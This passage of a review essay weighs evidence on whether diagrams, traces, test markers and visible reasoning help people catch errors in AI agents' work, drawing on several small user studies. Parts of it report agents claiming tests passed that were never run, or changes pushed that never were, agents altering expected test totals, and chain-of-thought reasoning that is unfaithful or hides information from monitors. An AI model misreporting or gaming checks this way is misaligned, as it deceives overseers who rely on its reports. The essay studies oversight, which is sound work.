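Twelve postgraduate students each did all ten tasks, half of them with the diagram and half with only the code, which had comments explaining each step. They had to decide whether the code was free of errors. The researchers supplied the prompts and made sure that everyone saw the same code first. Six people judged each task with each display, so the published percentages convert easily into numbers of people:

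| Faulty task | What was wrong with the code | Correct with diagram | Correct with code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Sorted values stored as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| A2 | Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| A4 | Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A5 | Didn't remove duplicates | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| B2 | Didn't remove duplicates | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| B4 | Combined values in the wrong way | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
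| All six | | 24 of 36 (67%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

On the four tasks with sound code, people were right 24 times out of 24 with the diagram and 23 out of 24 without it, so false alarms were rare either way. Tasks took an average of 141 seconds with the diagram and 136 seconds without it, so it didn't save time overall.

The advantage of three correct judgements comes entirely from A1, and without that task the score is 19 of 30 in both conditions. The code in A1 sorted numbers as if they were words, which would put a salary of 9,000 above one of 85,000. Xie and colleagues attribute the high score on this task to how easily people could open the data table, where an order like that looks wrong at a glance. The table is part of WaitGPT, so A1 counts in the tool's favour, but it is better evidence for looking at the data than for following the steps.

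Even the result on A1 could be luck. Seven of the twelve people got A1 right. If the display made no difference, randomly dividing the twelve into two groups of six would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

On the four tasks where the code left something out, people scored 14 of 24 both with and without the diagram. On the two where it did something wrong, they scored 10 of 12 with the diagram and 7 of 12 without. This would fit with diagrams helping people find only the errors they show, but A1 again accounts for the whole difference, so the pattern is suggestive at most. The lower score with the diagram on A4 comes from one person, so it isn't evidence that the diagram hid the missing filter.

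Participants' opinions were much more favourable than their scores. Ten of the twelve reported more confidence that the analysis was correct, perhaps because orderly steps look like careful work. They also rated the task as less mentally demanding. Reaching the same accuracy with less effort would be a good reason to use a diagram, but White and colleagues found that programmers' ratings of their own workload can miss extra effort.

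The added confidence is harder to justify. The researchers asked about confidence in a questionnaire at the end rather than after each judgement, so their data can't show whether people were surer of their correct answers than of their mistakes. They also told participants to look at the diagram, and acknowledge that people might use it differently unprompted.

### How big would a convincing experiment have to be?

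The experiment was far too small to settle whether the diagram helps. Suppose that the true hit rates are exactly the ones observed, 24/36 and 21/36. A standard formula gives the number of faulty items, $n$, that people would have to judge with each display for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

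Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two hit rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a difference. The expression in square brackets is about 0.465 and the squared difference is about 0.0069, so $n$ is roughly 525, compared with 36 in the study. Each participant judged three faulty items with each display, so the study would have needed about 175 participants instead of 12.

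The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. But one person's judgements tend to be similar, and some tasks are harder than others, so the right number could be somewhat higher or lower, though it would still be in the hundreds.

An improvement from 58% to 67% would be well worth having, because reviewers would catch about 83 more of every 1,000 faulty analyses. The study doesn't rule out a benefit of that size or a much larger one. By the same approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the diagram's effect runs from 14 percentage points worse to 31 points better. The result is therefore equally weak evidence for and against diagrams.

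### Letting people edit the steps

WaitGPT mostly shows people what the agent has just done. Older research on automation suggests that people understand a situation better when they keep some control over it, so a tool that lets them change each step before the next one runs might work better.

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two tools of this kind with GPT-4 Turbo. The first, Stepwise, divides the analysis into small goals. For each goal, it lists the model's assumptions, such as what a column's values look like, and the actions planned in response. The user can edit this list before the model writes the code for that goal. The second, Phasewise, covers the whole analysis in three passes of increasing detail, first listing assumptions about the columns and the output,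 then giving a plan, and finally writing the code. For comparison, the researchers also built an ordinary chat tool that wrote all the code at once and displayed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them.

Eighteen experienced Python users did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had altered the tasks and data so that the model always failed without help, and each task had two known problems. One task was to find the most popular dramas with a single genre. The model treated "Unknown" as a genre and overlooked some extreme vote counts. Participants knew their job was to find the model's mistakes. When they said their result was correct, the experimenter checked it and gave a hint if a problem remained.

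People felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with the chat tool, and found it easier to verify results and to intervene when something went wrong. But in 31 of the 108 attempts, they said they had succeeded while a problem remained. They needed 13 hints with the chat tool, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, differences that could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.606$). Average completion times ranged from about nine to eleven minutes and didn't differ clearly either.

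The direction of these results does favour Stepwise. If each hint came from a separate attempt, people announced success too early in 36% of attempts with the chat tool and 22% with Stepwise. A study would need about 164 attempts with each tool to detect that difference reliably, and this one had 36. People also did not finish four tasks with Stepwise and one with the chat tool, and some may have run out of time before they could announce a wrong answer.

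Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe the reports as evidence of perceived control, and say that future work should measure actual control. Their participants also disagreed about the extra steps. Some said that small steps made them think of unusual cases, while others wanted to see a result before putting effort into assumptions. Participants also felt significantly more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the chat tool.

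All three tools let people open the intermediate tables, and every participant did so. This feature is what seemed to help in WaitGPT's task A1. If seeing the data matters more than seeing the steps, it would make sense for the three tools to produce similar results.

Both 2024 studies are early results with models that are now old. The faulty scripts in Xie and colleagues' study were 5 to 25 lines long, so a patient reviewer could read all of the code. Current agents make fewer simple mistakes, such as sorting numbers as text, and their remaining errors may more often come from information nobody gave them. They also produce much longer analyses. A good overview should be more useful when nobody can read everything, but a missing step is harder to notice among 100 nodes than among four.

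### Does it help if the agent waits?

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool, PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that runs on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. PISTA pauses after each step that changes data or involves a decision that affects later steps. It explains what it did, shows the formula and the cells involved, and lets the user correct that step. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

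Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with an agent that made all its changes at once. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the other agent. They detected 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the other agent, but this count includes problems that the tool pointed out. The count also doesn't show what share of the errors people found, because the agents worked live and one session could contain more errors than another.

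After using PISTA, people did give fuller explanations of what the agent had done and why, with an average of 4.38 relevant points compared with 2.94 after using the other agent. This could mean pausing restores some of the comprehension that people lose when they only watch. But PISTA had also given them a written explanation of each step, so some may have been repeating what they had read. Their fuller explanations didn't lead to noticeably better spreadsheets.

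Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. Their data don't support a claim that strong. Participants said PISTA helped them catch errors they would otherwise have missed, but the comparison of success rates shows little sign of this. Like the WaitGPT study, this one was small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

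### A diagram that marks failed tests

ViseGPT is the one tool here with a large measured improvement. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *ViseGPT* that many users would rather know whether a script does what they asked than understand it in full. The tool therefore extracts requirements from the user's request and turns them into tests. A test might check that a column has no missing values, that every ID is unique, or that a rank lies between 1 and 5.

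ViseGPT runs these tests after each step of the script and draws the results as a chart. Each row is a step, shown next to the matching lines of code, and each column is a column of the data. A green rectangle means the data passed its tests at that step, and a red one means it failed. The user can click a red rectangle to see the failed test and the data that failed it, then send both back to the model and ask for a repair.

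Eighteen people each tried to repair four faulty scripts, using either ViseGPT or a plain chat tool with the same underlying model, Llama 3.3. Nine people used each tool on each task. On the four tasks, 9, 9, 5 and 8 people fixed the bug with ViseGPT, compared with 7, 3, 2 and 1 with the chat tool. In total, 31 of 36 attempts (86%) succeeded with ViseGPT and 13 of 36 (36%) with the chat tool. By the formula above, a study needs about 11 items per tool to detect a gap this wide, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

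The study measured repairs, a stricter measure than detection because a person has to find a bug before fixing it. But it can't show how much the drawing contributed, because ViseGPT users had both the chart and the tests, while the others had neither. A plain list of failed tests might have worked just as well. Every script was also faulty, and participants knew they were there to debug, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

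Two participants who used the chat tool on the rounding task stopped after one message. They got a reply from the model that the script was fine, and they saw nothing wrong when they looked themselves. A red rectangle would at least have contradicted that reply.

The task with the lowest score shows that noticing an error is sometimes easier than fixing it. The script had to rank five colours by their influence in a set of images, but it treated the colour codes #FF0000 and #ff0000 as different colours, so it produced more than five ranks. A test caught this, and all nine people using ViseGPT noticed. Six of them described only the symptom to the model, which then proposed poor repairs such as keeping just the first five rows, which would pass the test but leave the same colour split in two. Five of the nine eventually got a correct script.

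Tests like these could catch some missing steps. The request in task A4 asked for the highest salaries "currently", so a tool could in principle derive a rule that the answer must exclude anyone on leave, but it couldn't derive a rule about partial refunds from a request that never mentions them. ViseGPT also uses the same kind of model for both the tests and the script, so the tests aren't an independent check. Three of the 18 participants worried that a script could pass every test and still be wrong.

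### Following an analysis that runs for longer

*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these displays, is for agents that pursue several lines of analysis at once. It draws the run as a timeline from left to right. Each line of analysis has a card that shows its plan, then a summary of its findings when the work is done. Each column of the dataset is drawn as a continuous line that connects the cards of the analyses that use it. Users can click on a finding to make the agent pursue it, tell the agent to ignore a column, or stop one line of work while the others continue.

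In one case study, an analyst wanted to know what determined an unexplained popularity score in some Twitter data. The agent planned two analyses. The analyst paused both, cancelled the one about categories, and let the one about numerical columns go ahead. When that analysis found three related columns, the analyst added a plan to work out a formula from them. The analyst had much more influence than a person has when an agent returns a report an hour later.

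But the study measured only usability. Twelve students tried AdaLens, running on Gemini 3.1 models, and gave it an average of 87.08 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The researchers didn't test a comparison tool or count how many of the agent's errors the students caught. All twelve students thought AdaLens would suit long analyses better than a chat window, but they were comparing it with their memories of other tools. Two said that steering the agent well still required keeping up with it, which gets harder as agents become faster. The task session lasted only 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say longer runs still need testing.

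Diagrams of coding agents have even less evidence behind them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, draw an agent's successive attempts at a machine-learning problem as a tree. Attempts that crash are red, and those that run and produce a score are green. The researchers built the display for scientists who design such agents, and evaluated it through case studies. It should help those scientists see where an agent got stuck, but an attempt that produces a score despite a silent defect would also be green.

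### Can a display show what is missing?

A reviewer who doesn't think of a missing step needs something to compare the analysis with. This is often their own knowledge, but they may not use it much. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists working with a data-analysis agent consulted its written account of its work 50 times and its code 31 times, but drew on their existing knowledge of the data or the subject 14 times. People with less experience may hardly check at all. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) found only three attempts to verify the data among beginners who made charts with ChatGPT, even though some of them said it made mistakes.

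Several of these tools have a feature that could help, though it is usually less prominent than the diagram. Phasewise displays statistics for each column next to the model's assumptions. One participant saw "Unknown" in the list of genres there and immediately corrected the assumption. PISTA begins with an editable list of requirements and decisions, and several participants said the list revealed discrepancies they would have missed. AdaLens has a grid that shows how many findings involve each column. If an agent never looked at the column recording who is on leave, that column should be blank in the grid.

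A blank column is only a hint, since most analyses properly ignore most columns. But it gives the reviewer a specific question to ask, which an ordinary flow diagram doesn't. *VizCopilot* (2025) offers some encouragement from a related task, in which people used a display of the source material behind a workplace chatbot's answers. In one case, the chatbot had used material that looked right at first but was wrong, and 10 of 14 people spotted the problem from the display.

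*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether people notice a missing filter. The researchers asked 90 people to judge ten statements about visitors to an online shop. Four statements were wrong, two of them because the analysis had left out a filter. One statement was that email brought in roughly 45% of visits from people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had included every age group. Some participants saw a short panel with the steps behind each statement, some saw the code, and others saw no explanation.

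A panel like this puts the words "aged 45 to 70" beside a list of steps with no age filter, which makes the mismatch much easier to spot than in a whole diagram. People who saw the panels rated the wrong statements as less accurate than the other two groups did. But the display also marked each wrong claim, and the step that contradicted it, in red, so the experiment shows that people respond to a warning about a missing filter. Researchers would have to show the same panels without the red to find out whether people would notice the gap themselves.

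## Does reading an agent's list of actions help?

Diagrams suit data analyses because their code breaks down into standard operations. Many agents do less orderly work, such as searching websites or editing many files, and their users usually see a running list of actions with some commentary. In the main experiment on such lists, people caught just over half of the agent's wrong answers. A redesigned list did not change that share, but it made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

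### What people miss in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that operates a web browser as a person would. Its screen shows the plan, a short text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the pages it visited. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

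In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Excluding runs that broke down or ran out of time, participants and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe list in 5 of 10, and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

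The aquarium errors came from small decisions. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right total. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

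Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only if something in the result seemed off. An estimated ticket price looks like any other number once it is included in a total, so nothing prompted them to check the trace for it. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

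Reading the trace closely didn't always help either. In the one pizza order that failed, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

### Three ways to shorten it

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, then the assumptions the agent had made, instead of following the order of events. Participants judged finished answers and could consult the full trace at any time.

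Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the cited summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. However, each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants spent longest on wrong answers with the specification, about nine minutes, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the cited summary.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows whether the agent took sensible steps but not how well it carried them out. For example, it can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it read the wrong price there.

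People still wanted to see the process. They found the specification confusing without it and went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries. On average, they ranked the full trace best for checking but liked it least. The full trace contains the most evidence, but people would rather avoid the work of finding the relevant part.

### A better trace, the same number of errors found

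The final design linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption jumped to the matching text and screenshot, with the relevant words highlighted.

Twelve new people judged eight answers each, four with the original trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report overall accuracy of 73% with the original and 77% with the redesign. Their averages also make it possible to work out how many wrong answers people caught:

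| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy was higher with the redesign only because people raised two false alarms with the original trace. The hit rate was 54% with both displays. As in the WaitGPT study, the sample is too small to be conclusive. The same rough approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in hit rate from 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better, so the redesign could still have a useful or harmful effect on it.

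Catching the same errors 15% faster would be a modest but real benefit. However, the interval for that difference also includes zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people were about 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so their confidence was some guide to whether they should keep checking. With the redesign, that gap disappeared. This comparison includes only 11 mistaken acceptances per display, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero.

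The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the trace wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement. A real product that relied on the agent's reports could have the same weakness. Experiments would need to vary ticks and other visible steps separately to show whether they generally make people too trusting.

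### Why check by doing the task again?

Many participants in the final study did the task themselves in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference between the two displays, because someone who looks up the answer independently hardly needs either.

The participants' complaints suggest why they searched again. Every one of them felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong", and had to trust that the search was complete. A trace can show that the agent read a page correctly, but not whether a better page existed, and the obvious way to find that out is to search again.

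People who kept reading the trace often checked the parts that were easiest to verify. Nine of the twelve checked things like the agent's arithmetic, and some compared screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere. The programmers who reran a supplied example and missed the silent defect similarly relied on an easy check.

In the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, repeating the task raises $d$, the chance of finding an error, but it also raises $c$, the effort of checking, to about the effort of doing the work. That is practical for a five-minute question about ticket prices but would defeat the purpose of giving an agent a 12-hour programming job. Several participants said they wouldn't make such an effort in everyday use, so hit rates outside the laboratory may well be lower than 54%.

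### A reasonable trace with a wrong answer

An invented example shows how an error can survive a careful reading. The online shop is in California, and it wants to put an extra person on customer chat on the day of the week when it gets the most orders. A data-analysis agent looks at 12 weeks of winter orders and leaves this trace:

1. Opened the orders table and found the time of each order in the column "created_at".
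2. Checked that column for missing values and found none.
3. Removed test orders and duplicates.
4. Converted each time to a day of the week.
5. Averaged the number of orders for each day over the 12 weeks.
6. Confirmed that the daily counts add up to the total number of orders.
7. Reported that Monday is busiest, with 650 orders, and that Sunday has 550.

Every step is sensible, and the agent checked its own work. But the database stores times in UTC, the international reference time, which is eight hours ahead of California in winter. Any order placed after 4 p.m. on Sunday therefore counts as a Monday order.

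Suppose the shop gets 500 orders on Saturday, 700 on Sunday and 550 on Monday, of which 200, 350 and 250 come after 4 p.m. The agent's Sunday figure is the 350 earlier Sunday orders plus 200 from Saturday evening, or 550. Its Monday figure is the 300 earlier Monday orders plus 350 from Sunday evening, or 650, so the shop schedules the extra person for Monday even though Sunday is busier.

The error is in step 4, where the agent assumed the times were local. It never wrote that assumption down, so a reviewer can read all seven lines and find nothing false. The reviewer could also correctly tick "uses all 12 weeks" and "excludes test orders". Repeating the analysis from the same table would probably repeat the mistake, but a glance at the shop's sales page, which shows local time, would reveal it.

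One extra line, "assumes that order times are in California time", would give the reviewer something they could check in a minute. This is the best argument for listing assumptions, and participants in the second and third studies valued such lists. But somebody has to identify the assumptions first, and the researchers wrote theirs by hand from the agent's reasoning, which wouldn't mention time zones if the agent never considered them. A separate program that looks for hidden decisions might do better.

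### Preventing errors and correcting them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants working on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between the person and the agent, and in how much they involved the person.

The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people faced problematic actions than whether they could correct them. Agents took fewer such actions under strategies built around a plan, but people did not become correspondingly better at stepping in when one appeared. No strategy was best on every subjective rating, and trust was the rating that differed most clearly between situations.

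A plan can help by reducing the number of bad actions, even if people catch the same share of them. Suppose that an agent does something problematic in 20 of 100 runs without a plan and in 10 with one, and that people stop 40% of these actions either way. The plan then cuts the number that get through from 12 to 6, even though people are no more vigilant. This fits how experienced developers already work, putting more effort into planning than into watching.

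Chen and colleagues also found that whether people stepped in depended both on which controls they had and on whether they recognised, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement. At step 4 of the weekday analysis, converting times to days looks like routine work, so a stop button doesn't help. A plan that only listed "count orders by weekday" wouldn't help much either. It would have to prompt someone to ask what the times mean.

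### Does the agent's report match its actions?

The traces discussed so far were mostly accurate but incomplete. A trace's text can also be wrong, as with the missing item in the pizza order. Ordinary software records each command and file edit in the trace as it happens, while the model writes the plan, the commentary and the closing report. Many reviewers mainly read the closing report.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these records in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

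It's reasonable for a report to be short, since readers don't want a paragraph about every file the agent opened, but its length is a poor guide to whether developers will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where they did, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

The researchers also asked whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. They sorted the contents of the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ into types such as reading, writing and running commands, and then calculated

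$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where $|R|$ is the number of items in the report and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose that an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but actually reads, edits, reads and edits. Its report mentions an edit and a test run. Both items match the plan, but only the edit matches the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan.

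The median score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans. Reports tended to be closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and to resemble the plan when the agent had largely abandoned it. A developer who approved the plan could then read a report that seems to confirm the agent followed it, although the agent did something else.

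Some of this pattern could be a product of how the match was measured. A repetitive log, such as one that contains only edits, will be a poor match for any plan or report that mentions several kinds of action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same result after controlling for the lengths of the three records, but controlling for length doesn't fully account for repetition. Departing from a plan is also not a sign of bad work. Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, and those that departed further from their plans were no more likely to need later corrections.

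Individual cases are easier to interpret. In one, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had never run a test. Every command in its log was a text search through the test files. In another, the agent reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The researchers tried to count false claims like these with a language model, but its judgments matched their own hand-checking poorly and were too lenient toward the agents, so they drew no conclusion about how common such claims are.

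In cases like these, a list of actions is very useful. A reviewer who reads "all tests pass" can search the log for the command that runs the tests in a few seconds, without understanding the other 58 actions. A log is much better for checking a particular claim than for reading from beginning to end. This check still wouldn't have protected the sales report, because the refund agent did run the tests, but only after changing the expected totals.

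### Does visible reasoning show how the model decided?

Many agents also display a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the result. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three, and no leading developer publishes results from a full set of tests.

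Visible reasoning may also be getting less informative. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported a substantial drop from earlier models in how well people or software could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

Even when a reasoning step does affect the answer, this may not be obvious from the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step by restarting a model from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that look almost equally important. The first time, this had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer. The second time, the model found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

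Fewer than one step in fifty made a clear difference in the main set of problems. AI judges that saw only the text were poor at identifying those steps. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, but mostly when the final answer was wrong. The study used small models and mathematics problems, and it didn't test human readers, who might do better or worse.

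Du and colleagues also gave a model 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, with and without a hint about the answer. Without the hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly affected the answer. With the hint, only 15% did, so in most cases the answer was practically settled before the model began writing out its reasoning. A reviewer who checked that reasoning line by line would mostly be checking text that had no influence on the answer.

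Visible reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, though this advantage may be fragile. If an agent writes that it will delete a failing test to finish sooner, that is a valuable warning. Reviewers can also compare the reasoning with the agent's actions. *Just Do It!?*, a study of nine models used as computer-use agents, found failures in which the actions diverged from the stated reasoning.

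However, looking for misbehaviour is different from looking for honest mistakes. To judge the weekday analysis, a reviewer needs to know whether the order times are in UTC, and the model's reasons for choosing its method don't settle that. Its visible reasoning could faithfully show how it reached the answer and never mention time zones, because they played no part.

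## Do visible steps make people trust a result too much?

In most experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning tended to trust the model more or follow it more often, but they seldom got much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning that never mentions time zones can therefore do harm by making the reviewer less doubtful. The exceptions were mostly tasks where the explanation made mistakes easy to spot. Nearly all of this research used puzzles, quiz questions and simple decisions, so it only partly applies to code.

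### Ten logic problems, three displays

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Each problem came with an AI chat, which people had to use at least once before answering. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the model's reasoning, and the third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers hoped this last design would make people think for themselves. They chose problems on which the models scored exactly 5 out of 10, so anyone who copied every answer would also score 5.

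| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Showing people the model's reasoning, either summarized or in full, raised their trust and their enjoyment (how interesting and exciting they found the tool) but didn't help them solve more problems. People who saw only answers solved 1.18 more problems than they would have by copying the model's answers, compared with 0.46 more for people who saw the full reasoning, so the full-reasoning group seems to have added less thinking of its own. In their comments, 35% of the full-reasoning group described using the model as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary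 group.

The group that saw the full reasoning also overestimated its performance the most. All three groups guessed that they had solved about eight problems, but this group had solved fewer than the others.

People's confidence in a single answer was also a poor guide to whether it was right. On a scale from 0 to 100, they were only about 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whichever display they had. Those who said they planned carefully and monitored their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. A company may therefore learn little by asking its reviewers how carefully they check an agent's work.

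The drop in scores is the least certain of these results. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for the group that saw full reasoning. Two models with the same score can make different mistakes, and one model's mistakes may be more persuasive. The comparison between the other two groups is cleaner because both used GPT-5. In that comparison, a summary raised trust and enjoyment but did not change accuracy.

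### Why enjoyment and not trust?

Fernandes and colleagues also used mediation analysis to study how a display leads people to overestimate themselves. This method multiplies the display's effect on a feeling by the strength of the association between that feeling and overestimation, with the display held constant. Showing the full reasoning raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of enjoyment was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. The indirect effect through enjoyment is therefore 0.45 × 0.15, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

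When the researchers analysed trust alone, they also found an indirect path through it to overestimation. But people who enjoyed the session also tended to trust the AI, and when the analysis included both enjoyment and trust, only enjoyment still predicted overestimation. This makes some sense, since trusting the machine is different from overestimating oneself. The researchers' explanation is processing fluency, the tendency to think one has understood material because it is easy and pleasant to take in.

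However, the effect through enjoyment is small, at about 0.14 of a problem, or a fifth of the difference in overestimation between the full-reasoning and answer-only groups. Most of that difference came from the lower scores. People also rated their enjoyment after finishing, so some may have enjoyed the session because they believed they had done well. The estimates were 0.15 for enjoyment and 0.09 for trust, so a slightly different questionnaire might have produced a larger estimate for trust. The result is a good reason to study enjoyment, but it doesn't rule out trust as a cause of overestimation.

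### When the person knows something the model doesn't

The online shop's developer knows that the shop gives partial refunds, but the agent doesn't. To catch the refund defect, the developer has to remember this while reading a confident account of a finished fix. Failing to do so isn't quite the same mistake as overestimating one's score on a logic test.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested a similar situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people play hiring managers and judge 40 candidates from ratings of education and experience. For the last 20 candidates, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the model couldn't see this rating. Participants decided alone, saw the model's recommendation, and then decided again. Some saw no reasoning,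 some saw one line of argument for the recommendation, and others saw three.

For the last 20 candidates, people agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one.

"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for this, because people who saw the reasoning still got most of the benefit of their own knowledge. Part of the shortfall may come from the first 20 candidates, where the model was more accurate than they were. Seeing the reasoning made people defer to the model more there, which made them slightly more accurate and left less room to improve. Even so, the reasoning made people more likely to agree with the model in the rounds where they knew it was missing the most important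 fact.

The participants in the hiring experiment also had that fact on the screen. A developer has to remember partial refunds unprompted, so a persuasive trace has more opportunity to distract them from it. The experiment couldn't measure this effect.

### Do people notice when the reasoning is bad?

More trust would be good if people gave it mainly to sound reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to accept or reject a model's answers to factual questions. Each person saw six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with a planted flaw in the reasoning. The reasoning appeared at once, after a short delay, or only when the person pressed a button.

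People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. The timing made no detectable difference, but with 22 or 23 people per version, the study could have been too small to detect a modest one.

An answer shown with flawed reasoning could still be correct, so an 86% acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that people trusted too much. In the published example, the reasoning wrongly puts Miami in California, but the answer is that Miami isn't on the West Coast, so accepting it is the right decision. The experiment therefore shows that people react to some flaws, but not how often bad reasoning leads them to accept a wrong answer.

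The last sentence of the reasoning affected whether people accepted an answer at least as much as the flaw did. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, and 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt. The researchers had added these sentences to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so they didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound.

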